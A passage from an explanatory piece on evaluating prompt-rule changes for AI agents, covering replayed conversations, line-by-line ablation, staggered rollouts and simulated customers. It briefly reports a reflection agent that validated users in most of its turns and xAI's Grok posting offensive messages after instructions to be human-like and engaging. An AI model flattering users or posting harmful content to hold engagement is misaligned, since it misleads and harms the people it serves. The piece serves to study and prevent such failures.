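But a replay doesn't show how the customer would have reacted. Udeshi and colleagues prefer live tests partly because their main measures depend on what students do next, which can't be observed by replaying a single reply. Later parts of a stored conversation also reflect the old rules. A customer may have sent a photo only because the agent asked for it, so replaying the payment decision without the photo rule would give the agent evidence it wouldn't have had without that rule.

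It can also be hard to predict from stored conversations how often an instruction will matter. Velez and colleagues replayed real conversations to estimate how often their chatbot would mention basic income. They expected nearly everyone in the group to come across the subject, but only a third had after five weeks. They then added economic news and suggested topics to the service for all groups, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

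Offline tests can miss a harmful rule if they measure the wrong things. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that limited the coding agent's final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and the text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of internal tests found no problem. While investigating complaints about quality, engineers removed lines from the prompt and measured each line's effect on a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop with the instruction in place, and Anthropic withdrew it four days after its release.

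xAI also tested individual lines after its chatbot Grok posted offensive messages on X in July 2025. The company's statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, attributes the behavior to three lines found through "multiple ablations and experiments". One told the chatbot to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. The faulty update had been live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Such tests can trace a failure to a few lines, but here they came too late for the people who had read the posts.

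Another option is to compare two wordings that both protect the customer. One version of the hand-over rule could require the agent to call a human immediately, and the other could require it to give basic first-aid advice while doing so. This comparison can show which wording works better, but not how much either improves on having no rule. With 200 cases a month, it would detect only a large difference.

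The two wordings should be tested at the same time. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an AI agent for personal reflection validated users in 84% of its turns when the prompt contained a mild caution against doing so. In a later study with a stronger warning, it did so in 52%. The later study also had different participants, so the stronger wording may not have caused the whole drop.

In a staggered introduction, everyone eventually gets the new rule, and a random draw decides the order. Suppose the company adds a new injury rule in ten cities, two each week. Each week, it can compare the cities that have the rule with those still waiting, which avoids mistaking the effect of a holiday for an effect of the rule. But ten cities provide much less information than thousands of separately assigned customers, and the comparison ends once every city has the rule. The method also can't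 measure the effect of a rule that is already in force everywhere, unless the company is changing it.

When changes overlap, a staggered introduction can be hard to interpret. Anthropic released three harmful changes to Claude Code on March 4, March 26 and April 16, 2026, each affecting different users. Together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline in quality, and engineers at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation. A company should either introduce one rule at a time or randomize each rule separately and record which customers have it.

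Researchers can use simulated customers to test any rule over a whole conversation. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) uses them to test support agents on 132 policy cases, including 34 in which the agent must transfer the customer. The simulated customers differ in how they talk and how they react to a refusal. The researchers limit their conclusions to these cases.

Adding more simulated customers makes the result more precise, but not more realistic. *AgentA/B* (2025) generated 100,000 of them to test web pages. With that many, the delivery company could measure a tiny difference between two refund rules, but the difference might not exist among real customers. A simulation of separate conversations would also leave out real customers who learn over several months that the agent pays every small claim.
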